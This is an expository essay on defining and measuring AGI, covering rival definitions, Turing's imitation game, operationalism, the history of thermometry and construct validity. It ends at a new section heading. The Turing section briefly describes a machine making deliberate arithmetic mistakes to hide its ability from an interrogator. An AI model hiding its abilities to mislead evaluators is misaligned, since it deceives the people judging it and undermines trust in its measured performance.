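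But the term "AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, but everyone who uses the word is thinking of height. Someone who judges AGI by whether a system can do office work and someone who judges it by how well the system learns are thinking of different properties, so an exact threshold for one property would not satisfy the person who means the other.

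People usually resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend, and Toner recommends something similar. She wants people who predict a great change to name the event that will cause it, such as the full automation of AI research, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. She accepts "superintelligence" as a term for AI far beyond today's, which she considers as fuzzy as "AGI" but still distant enough to be useful. By her reasoning, that term will also stop being useful as AI gets closer to it. Even "the full automation of AI research" leaves some room for argument, for example over whether a person may still choose the research questions.

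### A dispute about values

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Competent speakers argue endlessly about how to apply these terms, because the terms express approval as well as describe. Aguilera Briones finds much of the same pattern in AGI. "Intelligence" is a term of approval, it has many parts, new cases can change how people apply it, and rival groups use it knowing that others disagree.

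He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the condition that the rivals recognise a shared example. Humans are the obvious candidate, but some researchers deny that even humans have general intelligence. He uses the partial resemblance only to predict that more evidence about what machines can do will not settle the argument by itself.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, explain how values enter the definitions. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, because anyone who defines it has to decide which conditions of the body are bad. Likewise, anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having in a machine. The table shows some of the choices they found.

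| Question | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which work counts? | Economically valuable work | Also work that people value for other reasons |
| Does it need a body? | Yes, for tasks such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | No, mental tasks are enough |
| Does its inner working matter? | Yes, it should think as people do | No, only results matter |
| What should it match? | One person | A firm, or humanity as a whole |
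| Must it judge its goals? | No, it only has to achieve them | Yes, it should be able to tell whether they are worth pursuing |

People disagree sharply about whether an agent's goals affect how intelligent it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that is extremely good at filling the world with paperclips and has no other aim. Many AI researchers would call it highly intelligent because they define intelligence as skill in achieving whatever goals an agent has. Someone who thinks intelligence includes knowing what is worth doing would disagree, even if both had watched the same machine.

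Values do not explain every disagreement, though. Two managers who care only about the cost of office work could still disagree about the contract-drafting model because one doubts it would draft next year's contracts well. They could settle this by testing the model on unfamiliar contracts.

A definition that expresses values can also stay fixed. Defining poverty involves a judgement about what people need, but a government can define it as income below a stated level and count the poor every year. People who think the level is too low can still check the count. Conflicting values therefore make it unlikely that everyone will accept one definition of AGI, but they do not prevent anyone from stating one and keeping to it.

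### AGI as a goal for research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, draw a practical conclusion from the dispute. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
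- **Supercharging bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute, for example that a model has "imagination" because it links objects to their context.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of the examples given.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt, as when researchers chase top benchmark scores for the sake of reputation.
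- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalised exclusion:** the people whom a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

The paper recommends three remedies: more specific goals, a greater variety of goals, and a wider range of people choosing them. It does not treat disagreement as a defect in itself. It cites a view that continuing disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the concept adapt to new technology. Researchers also study fairness even though several of its definitions are mathematically incompatible.

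Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues admit they cannot rule out that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps. They grant that *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind's earlier framework, arguably reduces the illusion of consensus by setting out what people disagree about. But they think people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the term has such cultural weight that careful definitions will not stop the hype.

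These are objections to how people use the word, and most of them would apply even if everyone agreed on its meaning. For example, a school can define its exam pass rate precisely and still do harm by pursuing nothing else. The objection about the illusion of consensus does concern meaning, but it shows only that "AGI" currently has several meanings.

### Whether any intelligence is general

A more radical objection is that nothing could be generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, then the departing chief AI scientist of Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that the concept "makes absolutely no sense", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that he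 thinks people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems beyond them. His example of a human weakness was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he described the brain as an approximation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. He argued that such a system can, in theory, learn anything computable. He also found it remarkable that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

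LeCun, Goldfeder and two co-authors answered him in February 2026. They deny that they confused the two ideas, and say that humans have neither universal nor general intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they doubt, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who was world chess champion for a decade. They say people call him good at chess because he beats other people, but it is not especially hard to write a program that plays much better.

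Neither side's argument settles what "general" means. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, so being a Turing machine is not enough to make something generally intelligent. LeCun's count of possible problems sets too strict a standard, because most of those problems resemble the patternless sequences described earlier, which nobody needs to predict.

Goldfeder and colleagues say a definition of AGI must be feasible, consistent (if it claims to be general, it must be general) and assessable. They find fault with every definition they examine.

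| Definition | Fault | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult | Inconsistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis: do nearly any cognitive task that humans can | Inconsistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Chollet: learn new skills efficiently | Inconsistent | Chollet admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense |
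| *Levels of AGI*: do a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Infeasible | No system with finite resources could perform so broadly |
| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Infeasible | No finite system could do well in every computable environment |
| OpenAI's charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Inconsistent and unassessable | It covers only some tasks, and testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks |

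In the table, a definition that covers every task counts as infeasible, and one that covers fewer counts as not really about generality, so almost no definition can succeed. But "general" does not usually mean "universal". A general hospital treats a wide range of illnesses, but not all of them. *The Relativity of AGI* starts from a similar dilemma. Some problems provably cannot be solved by any program, and if a definition is limited to solvable problems, that limit supplies most of its content. Majumdar keeps the term but requires people to state the limit.

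The objection that Legg and Hutter's formula is infeasible also seems mistaken. The formula gives every agent a degree of intelligence and does not require any agent to reach the top of the scale. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. They treat the tasks as separate, but learning to read helps with both law and medicine. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can improve performance, but point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another.

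### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), the ability to learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do and to take on useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns. They expect specialised systems to do best, and argue that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. However, they allow that a broad system might keep up with specialists if it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. A user would have good reason to call such a system general.

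They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to him calling human-like adaptability "general" and using humans as the benchmark. They argue that the wording matters because a field that mistakes human intelligence for general intelligence may aim only to imitate humans. This is a reason to aim higher, but it does not show that Chollet's definition is meaningless.

SAI shares some of AGI's problems. Among tasks outside human ability, Goldfeder and colleagues include only those with "utility", to exclude endless useless ones. They do not define "utility", but mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards. If SAI can be restricted this way, it is hard to see why a definition of AGI should fail for covering only important tasks.

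Speed of learning also doesn't give a single measure until somebody decides how to combine the tasks. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 1 hour and nursing in 100, while another takes 20 hours for each. The second system is faster by the ordinary average, at 20 hours against 50.5, but the first is faster by the geometric mean, at 10 hours against 20. Both averages are reasonable, but they differ on which system is closer to SAI.

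### Many dimensions and no single scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, treats this as a problem for any ranking of minds. They reject the common picture in which AI progresses from narrow ability to human level and then to superintelligence. Someone could divide thinking into types of task, weight each one and calculate a score of, say, 3.56. But someone else could choose different types and weights and get a very different score from an equally plausible measure.

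Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a single scale, that mistake would suggest the system was far below human level. They compare it to human susceptibility to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers fooled by altered images were responding consistently to features that people cannot see.

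The lack of a single scale still leaves some comparisons possible. Suppose three systems have these scores out of 100:

| System | Language | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 20 |

B beats A whatever the weights, because it is better at both. C beats B only if language gets more than 60 per cent of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some comparisons don't depend on the weights, and write that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric". "AGI" could therefore mean a system that is clearly broad on every reasonable weighting, with no answer for systems that are clearly broad on only some of them.

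How many cases fall in between depends partly on how strongly machines' abilities correlate. If they correlated perfectly, every weighting would give the same ranking. Krakauer found a strong general factor in language models, which suggests that many of their abilities are correlated. However, his benchmarks were all written tests, and he also saw signs that newer models are specialising.

### Judging a claim without a shared definition

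Aguilera Briones assumes that the definitions will remain in dispute and proposes a way to examine claims of AGI anyway. Suppose the company that sells the contract-drafting model announces that it is AGI because it outperforms well-educated adults at many cognitive tasks. His procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Separate the definition from the evidence. The company's definition is that outperforming such adults at many tasks is enough. Its evidence is the model's results.
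2. Identify what the definition counts as an achievement. Here it is results on tasks, but it could have been replacing workers, reaching a level on a graded scale, having a full human cognitive profile, or learning efficiently.
3. Rate the definition low, partial or high on five criteria, with written reasons. For example, it rates low on breadth if the company can choose the tasks after seeing the results, and low on autonomy if it does not say whether a model that acts only on request can qualify.
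4. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it or appeal, and who may change the rules. The company's financial interest does not lower the ratings, because an interested party can still be right.
5. Apply the other kinds of definition to the same evidence. The model fails to match a full human profile because it forgets corrections, and a verdict on learning efficiency would require new tests.
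6. Report the verdicts separately, and state which choice of definition decides between them.

The outcome is a set of conditional answers, such as "AGI if results on these tasks are enough". The company could object that an office worker's replacement does not need a human kind of memory. Aguilera Briones would accept this as a legitimate argument for one definition if the company made it openly. When he tried the procedure on a similar claim, he found that part of the claim's appeal came from the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase for a complete range of abilities, but the claim required only better results on separate tasks.

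He rates a leading example of each kind of definition, though for definitions based on task results, he reconstructed the example from common usage.

| What the definition counts | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Standard of comparison | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing workers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
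| Level on a graded scale | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The ratings show which definitions are weak, but not which one is best. The human-profile definition of Hendrycks and colleagues ties with Chollet's definition based on efficient learning, although the same machine could qualify as AGI under one and not the other. A regulator who must decide whether a machine is AGI still has to choose a definition, and Aguilera Briones regards that choice as an exercise of institutional authority.

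He also considers the objection that his criteria reflect his interests and values, just as he says definitions of AGI do. He answers that he asks for openness rather than neutrality, and that he has no stake in whether a particular machine passes. He concedes that the criteria express his view of what a public judgement requires. No one will know whether other people would give the same ratings until they try.

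### Consequences for agreed tests

Agreed tests can still work well when a term is vague. Many countries set the age of adulthood at 18 without claiming to have discovered where childhood ends. Researchers could choose a pass mark for AGI in the same way, although a pass would show only that a system is AGI in the sense they chose.

Conflicting values are a greater threat, because a community has to agree on what is worth testing. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a test can avoid this conflict by serving only as a common language. *Levels of AGI* offers such a language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best test for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. People assessing risks, for instance, have to decide which risks matter most.

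They also cite research on how people come to take a measure for granted once they have organised money and work around it, as universities have with rankings. This would make it harder to replace a test meant to be temporary. Using several tests with different priorities would reduce this danger and fit the variety of goals that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended in 2025. They were sceptical of relying on ARC-style puzzles to broaden research, because publicity had turned the puzzles into another contest for top scores.

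LeCun and his co-authors show at most that no intelligence is general across all possible tasks, and an agreed test does not need to cover them all. If "general intelligence" were meaningless, no test could measure it, even one that researchers agreed on. They could still test how fast a system learns particular tasks, but not as a test of general intelligence.

The claim that intelligence has many separate dimensions poses a bigger problem, because every test uses only a sample of tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that a high IQ score does not show that a machine has the broad abilities that might accompany such a score in a person. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting separate scores, which avoids the need for weights but does not solve this problem.

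Random sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose testers publish a list of 10,000 office tasks, draw 200 at random, and find that a model succeeds on 160. They can estimate that it would succeed on roughly 74 to 86 per cent of the whole list, even if its abilities are only weakly correlated. The estimate doesn't cover nursing or any other work not on the list, so the testers would still have to agree on what the list should contain.

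## Can intelligence be measured before it is defined?

Testers who draw up a list of tasks need at least a rough idea of what belongs on it. Alan Turing tried to assume very little. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked whether machines can think, but declined to define "machine" and "think" by their normal use. If usage fixed their meaning, he argued, an opinion poll could answer the question. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

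### Turing's substitution

In the original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will guess wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman.

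Typed conversation hides appearance and voice and lets the interrogator ask about almost any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator requests a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After a pause of 30 seconds, the reply to the sum is 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would reveal it as a machine, so a machine can do better in the game by hiding an ability.

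Turing made modest claims for the game. He accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success would therefore count in a machine's favour, but failure would prove little. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This was a forecast, not a pass mark. Language models have since passed versions of the test.

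Turing considered the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but admitted he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the imitation game was a suitable replacement. To persuade them, he compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it by rote. This defence relies on an idea of understanding that does not come from the game. If "thinking" simply meant success in the game, Turing would not have needed to defend his choice.

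### Operationalism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman had gone further in 1927. He wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", meaning chiefly the operations used to measure it. This view became known as operationalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), it grew partly out of his laboratory work. Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep inventing new ways to measure them.

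Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a football pitch with a ruler or tape, but the distance to the Moon by timing light. He held that different operations give different concepts, which strictly ought to have different names. He allowed scientists to keep one name if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but he regarded this as a convenience.

Psychologists took up the idea eagerly. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured their hunger by the time since their last feeding. The best-known operational definition in psychology is older than Bridgman's book. In 1923 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test".

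Boring defined intelligence as what the tests test, but he offered this as a starting point "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He had observed that people differ greatly in their scores on an intelligence test, that they score about the same when they repeat it, and that a different test ranks them in nearly the same order. Researchers could extend the definition by finding what else correlates with the scores. Boring compared intelligence to power in physics, and special abilities to machines that use the power. Some competent army surgeons had scored low, and he inferred that they had acquired their skill relatively late.

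A year earlier the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, had warned readers not to think of an intelligence test as a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length and weight, he wrote, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. His point also applies when people and machines take the same test, because equal scores mean equal intelligence only if the test isolates the same quality in both.

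### The objection that a new test changes the subject

If each test defines its own concept, a new test cannot measure the old concept better. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 15 per cent on their successor, ARC-AGI-2. Many people would conclude that the first score overstated the model's ability to reason. A strict operationalist could say only that the model has a lot of one property and little of another. They also could not object that leaked answers had spoiled a test, because the name of the concept would then mean whatever the test measured after the leak.

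The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if a method of measurement completely defines a concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can sensibly ask whether it works. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would produce endless concepts of length and temperature. He added that scientists often have to change how they measure something when they discover new laws about it. They can do this only if the concept survives the change.

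Bridgman later conceded that his famous sentence was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". By the 1950s, many psychologists who still used operational definitions treated them as provisional and used several for the same concept. Defenders of agreed tests for AGI need no more than this weaker view, but they must still explain how one imperfect measure can correct another without a definition to judge both against.

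### How temperature became measurable

The best precedent is the history of temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang told in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*. Scientists built thermometers and corrected them against one another long before they had a sound theory of heat. Many thought heat was a fluid called caloric, but they disagreed about how it behaved, and physicists later abandoned the idea.

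People first judged temperature by touch. According to *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, in 1592 Galileo used the contraction of cooling air to draw water up a tube. A device that shows only whether something has become hotter or colder is called a thermoscope. People came to trust it because it mostly agreed with touch, and they could then use it to correct touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in ice, but a thermoscope gives one reading.

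To make readings that others could use, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Chang's book. In 1776, when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject, even the boiling point of water, seemingly an obvious choice, still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit among the best thermometers.

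Air pressure explained part of the difference. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air also contributed. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure gave a more reliable fixed point than the water.

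Fixed points did not determine what a thermometer should read at the temperatures in between. The table shows three thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 but give different readings in the same conditions between those points.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Finding out which liquid expands evenly as it warms requires knowing the true temperature at each step, which requires a thermometer already known to be right. De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the mixture's temperature. Mercury thermometers came closest to his calculations. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which the chemist John Dalton disputed.

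In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that a good type of thermometer should at least agree with others of its own type. He compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, one of them read 360.5 and another 354.0, according to NYU's notes. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when he filled them with air at different densities. Regnault had shown that mercury thermometers could not all be right, although he had not proved that air thermometers were.

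Other scientists extended the scale to temperatures at which ordinary thermometers failed. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and converted the result for one furnace to 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell argued that Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of silver was much too high, because silver melts soon after it glows bright red, and the little extra fuel this takes could not account for so great a rise in temperature. The methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were no better established than his, and in Chang's view their main strength was "their agreement with each other". At the cold end, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers, and all gave results near −40°C.

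It was only in the middle of the 19th century that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without relying on the behaviour of a particular substance. He and James Joule then worked out how to connect his abstract scale to real gas thermometers.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from knowledge they do not fully trust, use it to learn more, and then use what they learn to correct the starting point. He gives the example of his scratched glasses, which let him see well enough to notice the scratches.

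The process worked for temperature largely because instruments that relied on different physical effects converged on similar values. The discovery that temperature obeys simple laws, such as those relating it to the pressure and volume of a gas, also helped. If each liquid used in thermometers had ranked objects differently from hot to cold, or if the readings had predicted nothing else, people would have had little reason to believe that thermometers measured a single quantity.

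The scientists also started with some idea of what they were measuring. They assumed that fire makes things hotter and that a hot object and a cold one approach the same temperature when they touch. Daniell needed only rough knowledge of this kind to correct Wedgwood's numbers. The history therefore supports measuring something before defining it exactly, but only if one already has a concept of it.

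### Whether tests of AI converge

The evidence for AI is mixed. Krakauer found strong correlations among benchmarks, which suggest considerable convergence, but he used only written tests. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared more varied tests in *On the Measure of a Model* and found much less agreement. A model that scored higher on ARC-AGI did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. ARC-AGI scores also gave little indication of how well models would answer science questions, extract details from text or solve programming problems.

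Two AI tests can disagree and both be accurate, if one measures puzzle-solving and the other measures how much people like an answer. Researchers need some reason to think that two tests measure the same property before they can conclude from a disagreement that one is wrong, as they could with two thermometers in the same bath. Thermometer makers had such a reason, because the same fire raised the reading on all their instruments. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the early growth in model size, which Krakauer thinks raised scores together until companies began to specialise.

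Regnault's method has a related limit. It can reject an instrument that disagrees with others of its own type, but it cannot choose between two types that are each consistent. Similarly, two benchmarks may each give almost the same ranking every time testers write new questions for them, and still rank models differently from each other.

AI tests also lack laws comparable to the gas laws, which relate temperature to pressure and volume. Chen repeats Carnap's warning about psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it to anything else, and discarded it.

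Intelligence may also be the wrong kind of property for this method. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* compares Chang's history with the development of quality-of-life questionnaires, and argues that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. If Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that defining intelligence requires judging which abilities are worth having, intelligence resembles quality of life in this respect, and better instruments would not remove the disagreement about values.

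### Construct validity

Psychologists developed their own way of checking a measure against an unfinished theory. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to check a test's construct validity. A construct is a property, such as anxiety or intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and that psychologists infer from patterns in what people think, feel and do.

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from its connections to other constructs and to things that people can observe. To check a test, researchers use these connections to make predictions. Suppose they have devised a test of working memory. They might expect the scores to:

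- correlate strongly with scores on other tests of working memory;
- correlate less strongly with vocabulary;
- rise during childhood;
- fall when people have to do a second task at the same time.

Each successful prediction supports both the test and the theory behind it. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, so researchers revise whichever seems weakest and try again, much as the scientists Chang describes did.

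A construct such as working memory means more than any one test of it, which answers the objection to operationalism. A new test can measure working memory better if its scores fit the whole set of predictions about it more closely. But the evidence applies to the people the researchers studied, and the same questions can measure something else in another group or in a machine.

### Why a test valid for people may fail for machines

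Practice can make a test invalid even for people. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes two college students who practised for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. One reached 106 after another 350 hours. Such training usually improves little else. In a 2019 study, people who had trained on digits did no better with letters. A span of 82 digits reached through practice is therefore poor evidence of an exceptional memory in general, even though the test is the same.

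A language model may have had a lot of this kind of practice. Its training text may include the test questions, or thousands of similar ones, and outsiders cannot easily check because the text is so large. Chen points out that a model whose training overlapped with a test might outscore one that is better at everything else. Some engineers have also built programs specifically to solve IQ puzzles.

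Testers can write new questions and keep them secret, but this does not establish that machines' abilities correlate as people's do. Among people, scores on two mental tests correlate at about 0.5 on average. Someone who scores two standard deviations above the mean on one test, at about the 98th percentile, can expect to score about one standard deviation above it on another, at about the 84th. If the correlation among machines were zero, the first score would not help predict the second. A psychologist who assumed the human correlation would then overestimate a high-scoring machine's result on the second test, even if the first had been marked correctly.

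Experimenters were testing animals with mazes and puzzle boxes, but Boring would not call these intelligence tests until someone had shown that performance on them correlated with intelligence as he used the word. By the same reasoning, a machine's score on Raven's matrices is evidence of general ability only if machines that do well on the matrices also tend to do well on other tasks. Researchers would also have to repeat this check as training methods changed, because a company can raise one score without raising the others.

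The IQ scale is also a problem because it depends on how much people vary. Chen notes that an improvement from 50 to 55 would look small on this scale, even if it were a major advance for a machine.

### Intelligence as success at novel tasks

Gignac and Szodorai try to define human and artificial intelligence in parallel so that psychologists and computer scientists can use the same terms. In their operational definition, human intelligence is the "maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring" by means of perception and cognition. For artificial intelligence, they replace perception and cognition with computational algorithms. The main terms have specific meanings:

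- "Maximal capacity" refers to the best that a person or system can do. What people can do and what they usually do are different, and intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.
- A "novel" task is one that the test-taker has not met before, ideally of a kind that the test-taker did not even know would come up.
- A "standardized" task has the same instructions and procedure for everyone.
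- "Veridical scoring" means marking against answers that experts agree are correct.

Novelty is the most important condition. Gignac and Szodorai distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise. Achievement comes from instruction or practice in a particular field, and expertise is mastery after long practice. Passing the bar examination shows achievement, because candidates study for it. In April 2024, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown artificial achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of artificial intelligence. They were judging systems several generations older than GPT-6 Astra.

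Their definition avoids the main objection to Boring's slogan because it describes a class of acceptable tests and gives reasons for rejecting others. Testers can replace a test that has become familiar without changing the concept. However, novelty comes in degrees. A puzzle with new shapes may follow an old rule, and a new rule may combine two that the system has practised. Testers need to know what a system has already seen and decide how different a task must be, a difficulty Chollet's formula tried to express in numbers.

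One definition treats AGI as whatever accounts for the shared variation in AI systems' performance across a wide range of tasks. This follows psychologists' use of "general intelligence" for the g factor, which researchers have also found in dogs, deer and orangutans. Under this definition, AGI does not require high ability, so weak systems could show it too. Krakauer's general factor would be evidence of AGI in this sense.

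The definition is consistent with psychology but differs greatly from what most people mean when they ask whether a single system, such as GPT-6 Astra, is AGI.

### Measuring generality in place of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well across many tasks ("generality"), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters ("stability"), and that a real property called intelligence explains success ("realism"). They argue that evaluation needs only the generality assumption.

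Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer improves the robot's average performance across the three sports. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and builds a robot that fails at polo. A third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but Dhar and colleagues argue that no finite description of such a property could cover the sports' conflicting demands.

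The argument against the third engineer is weak. The hidden property is defined as a list of numbers, of any finite length, from which one can work out performance on each task. A list of the robot's three scores would meet that definition. Realism is therefore trivially true for these sports unless the list has to be short, and deciding whether a short list is enough requires evidence like Krakauer's.

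Their basic measure of generality is a system's expected score on tasks drawn from a stated distribution. They add that an average can hide important differences, because one system may fail only at the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails at trivial ones. They therefore plot a system's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h, and measure the spread, S:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

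Here h̄ is the average difficulty, weighted by the success rate. Generality is 1/S, so a system scores high if its successes fall within a narrow range of difficulty.

The formula can rate a less capable system as more general. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond, and another does the same up to difficulty 2. The first has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of 0.11, while the second has a spread of about 0.82 and a generality of 1.22. The second system's generality is about eleven times as high, although the first solves all the same tasks and many more. The formula is useful for comparing how predictably systems of similar ability succeed, but by itself it does not measure breadth.

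The average measures breadth if the distribution contains a wide range of tasks. Dhar and colleagues say that testers need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test, and can update it later. They also adapt a result from learning theory to show that more tasks give a better guarantee about performance on related tasks. The possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would roughly halve it.

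Replacing "intelligence" with "generality" helps by removing the question of what hidden property causes success, but somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks, as in Majumdar's definition.

### Rankings, trends and thresholds

How much agreement testers need beforehand depends on what they want from the results. Chen describes Carnap's distinction between concepts that classify things, those that compare them, and those that assign them numbers. "Warmer" is a comparative concept, and temperature in degrees is a quantitative one.

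Ranking requires less agreement than other kinds of measurement. Thermoscope users could tell which of two baths was hotter without degrees or fixed points. Similarly, if one model does better than another on every test, researchers can rank it higher without weighting the tests, though they have to agree on which tests are relevant. When the order differs between tests, researchers can report a ranking for each.

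To show that AI is improving, researchers also need scores that are comparable over time, which they can get by keeping the same test or by giving old and new tests to the same systems. To show how the speed of improvement is changing, they must establish that equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Suppose a bath warms so that the mercury thermometer in the table rises by 25 degrees every ten minutes. Over the same intervals, the alcohol thermometer rises by 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, and the water thermometer by 5, 21, 31 and 43. All three show that the bath is getting hotter, but only mercury shows it warming at a steady rate. Scores on two AI benchmarks could similarly both rise, with only one rising at an increasing rate.

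Setting a threshold requires the most agreement. A thermometer can show that a patient's temperature is 38°C, but doctors have to decide where a fever begins, which they can base on what happens to patients at different temperatures. Water has a boiling point whatever anyone decides, although scientists had to specify the conditions. Nobody has found a comparable point at which a machine's abilities change abruptly from narrow to general. Testers who want to announce that a system has become AGI must therefore agree on the tasks, how to combine the scores, whom to compare the system with, and what level is enough, and together those decisions form a working definition of AGI.

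## How do tests that are agreed and replaced over time work?

An evolving consensus test is one that a community accepts as its current measure of AGI and expects to revise or replace. The tasks, scoring and comparison group stay the same long enough to compare systems, then change as systems improve or researchers find faults in the test.

### Decathlons for machines

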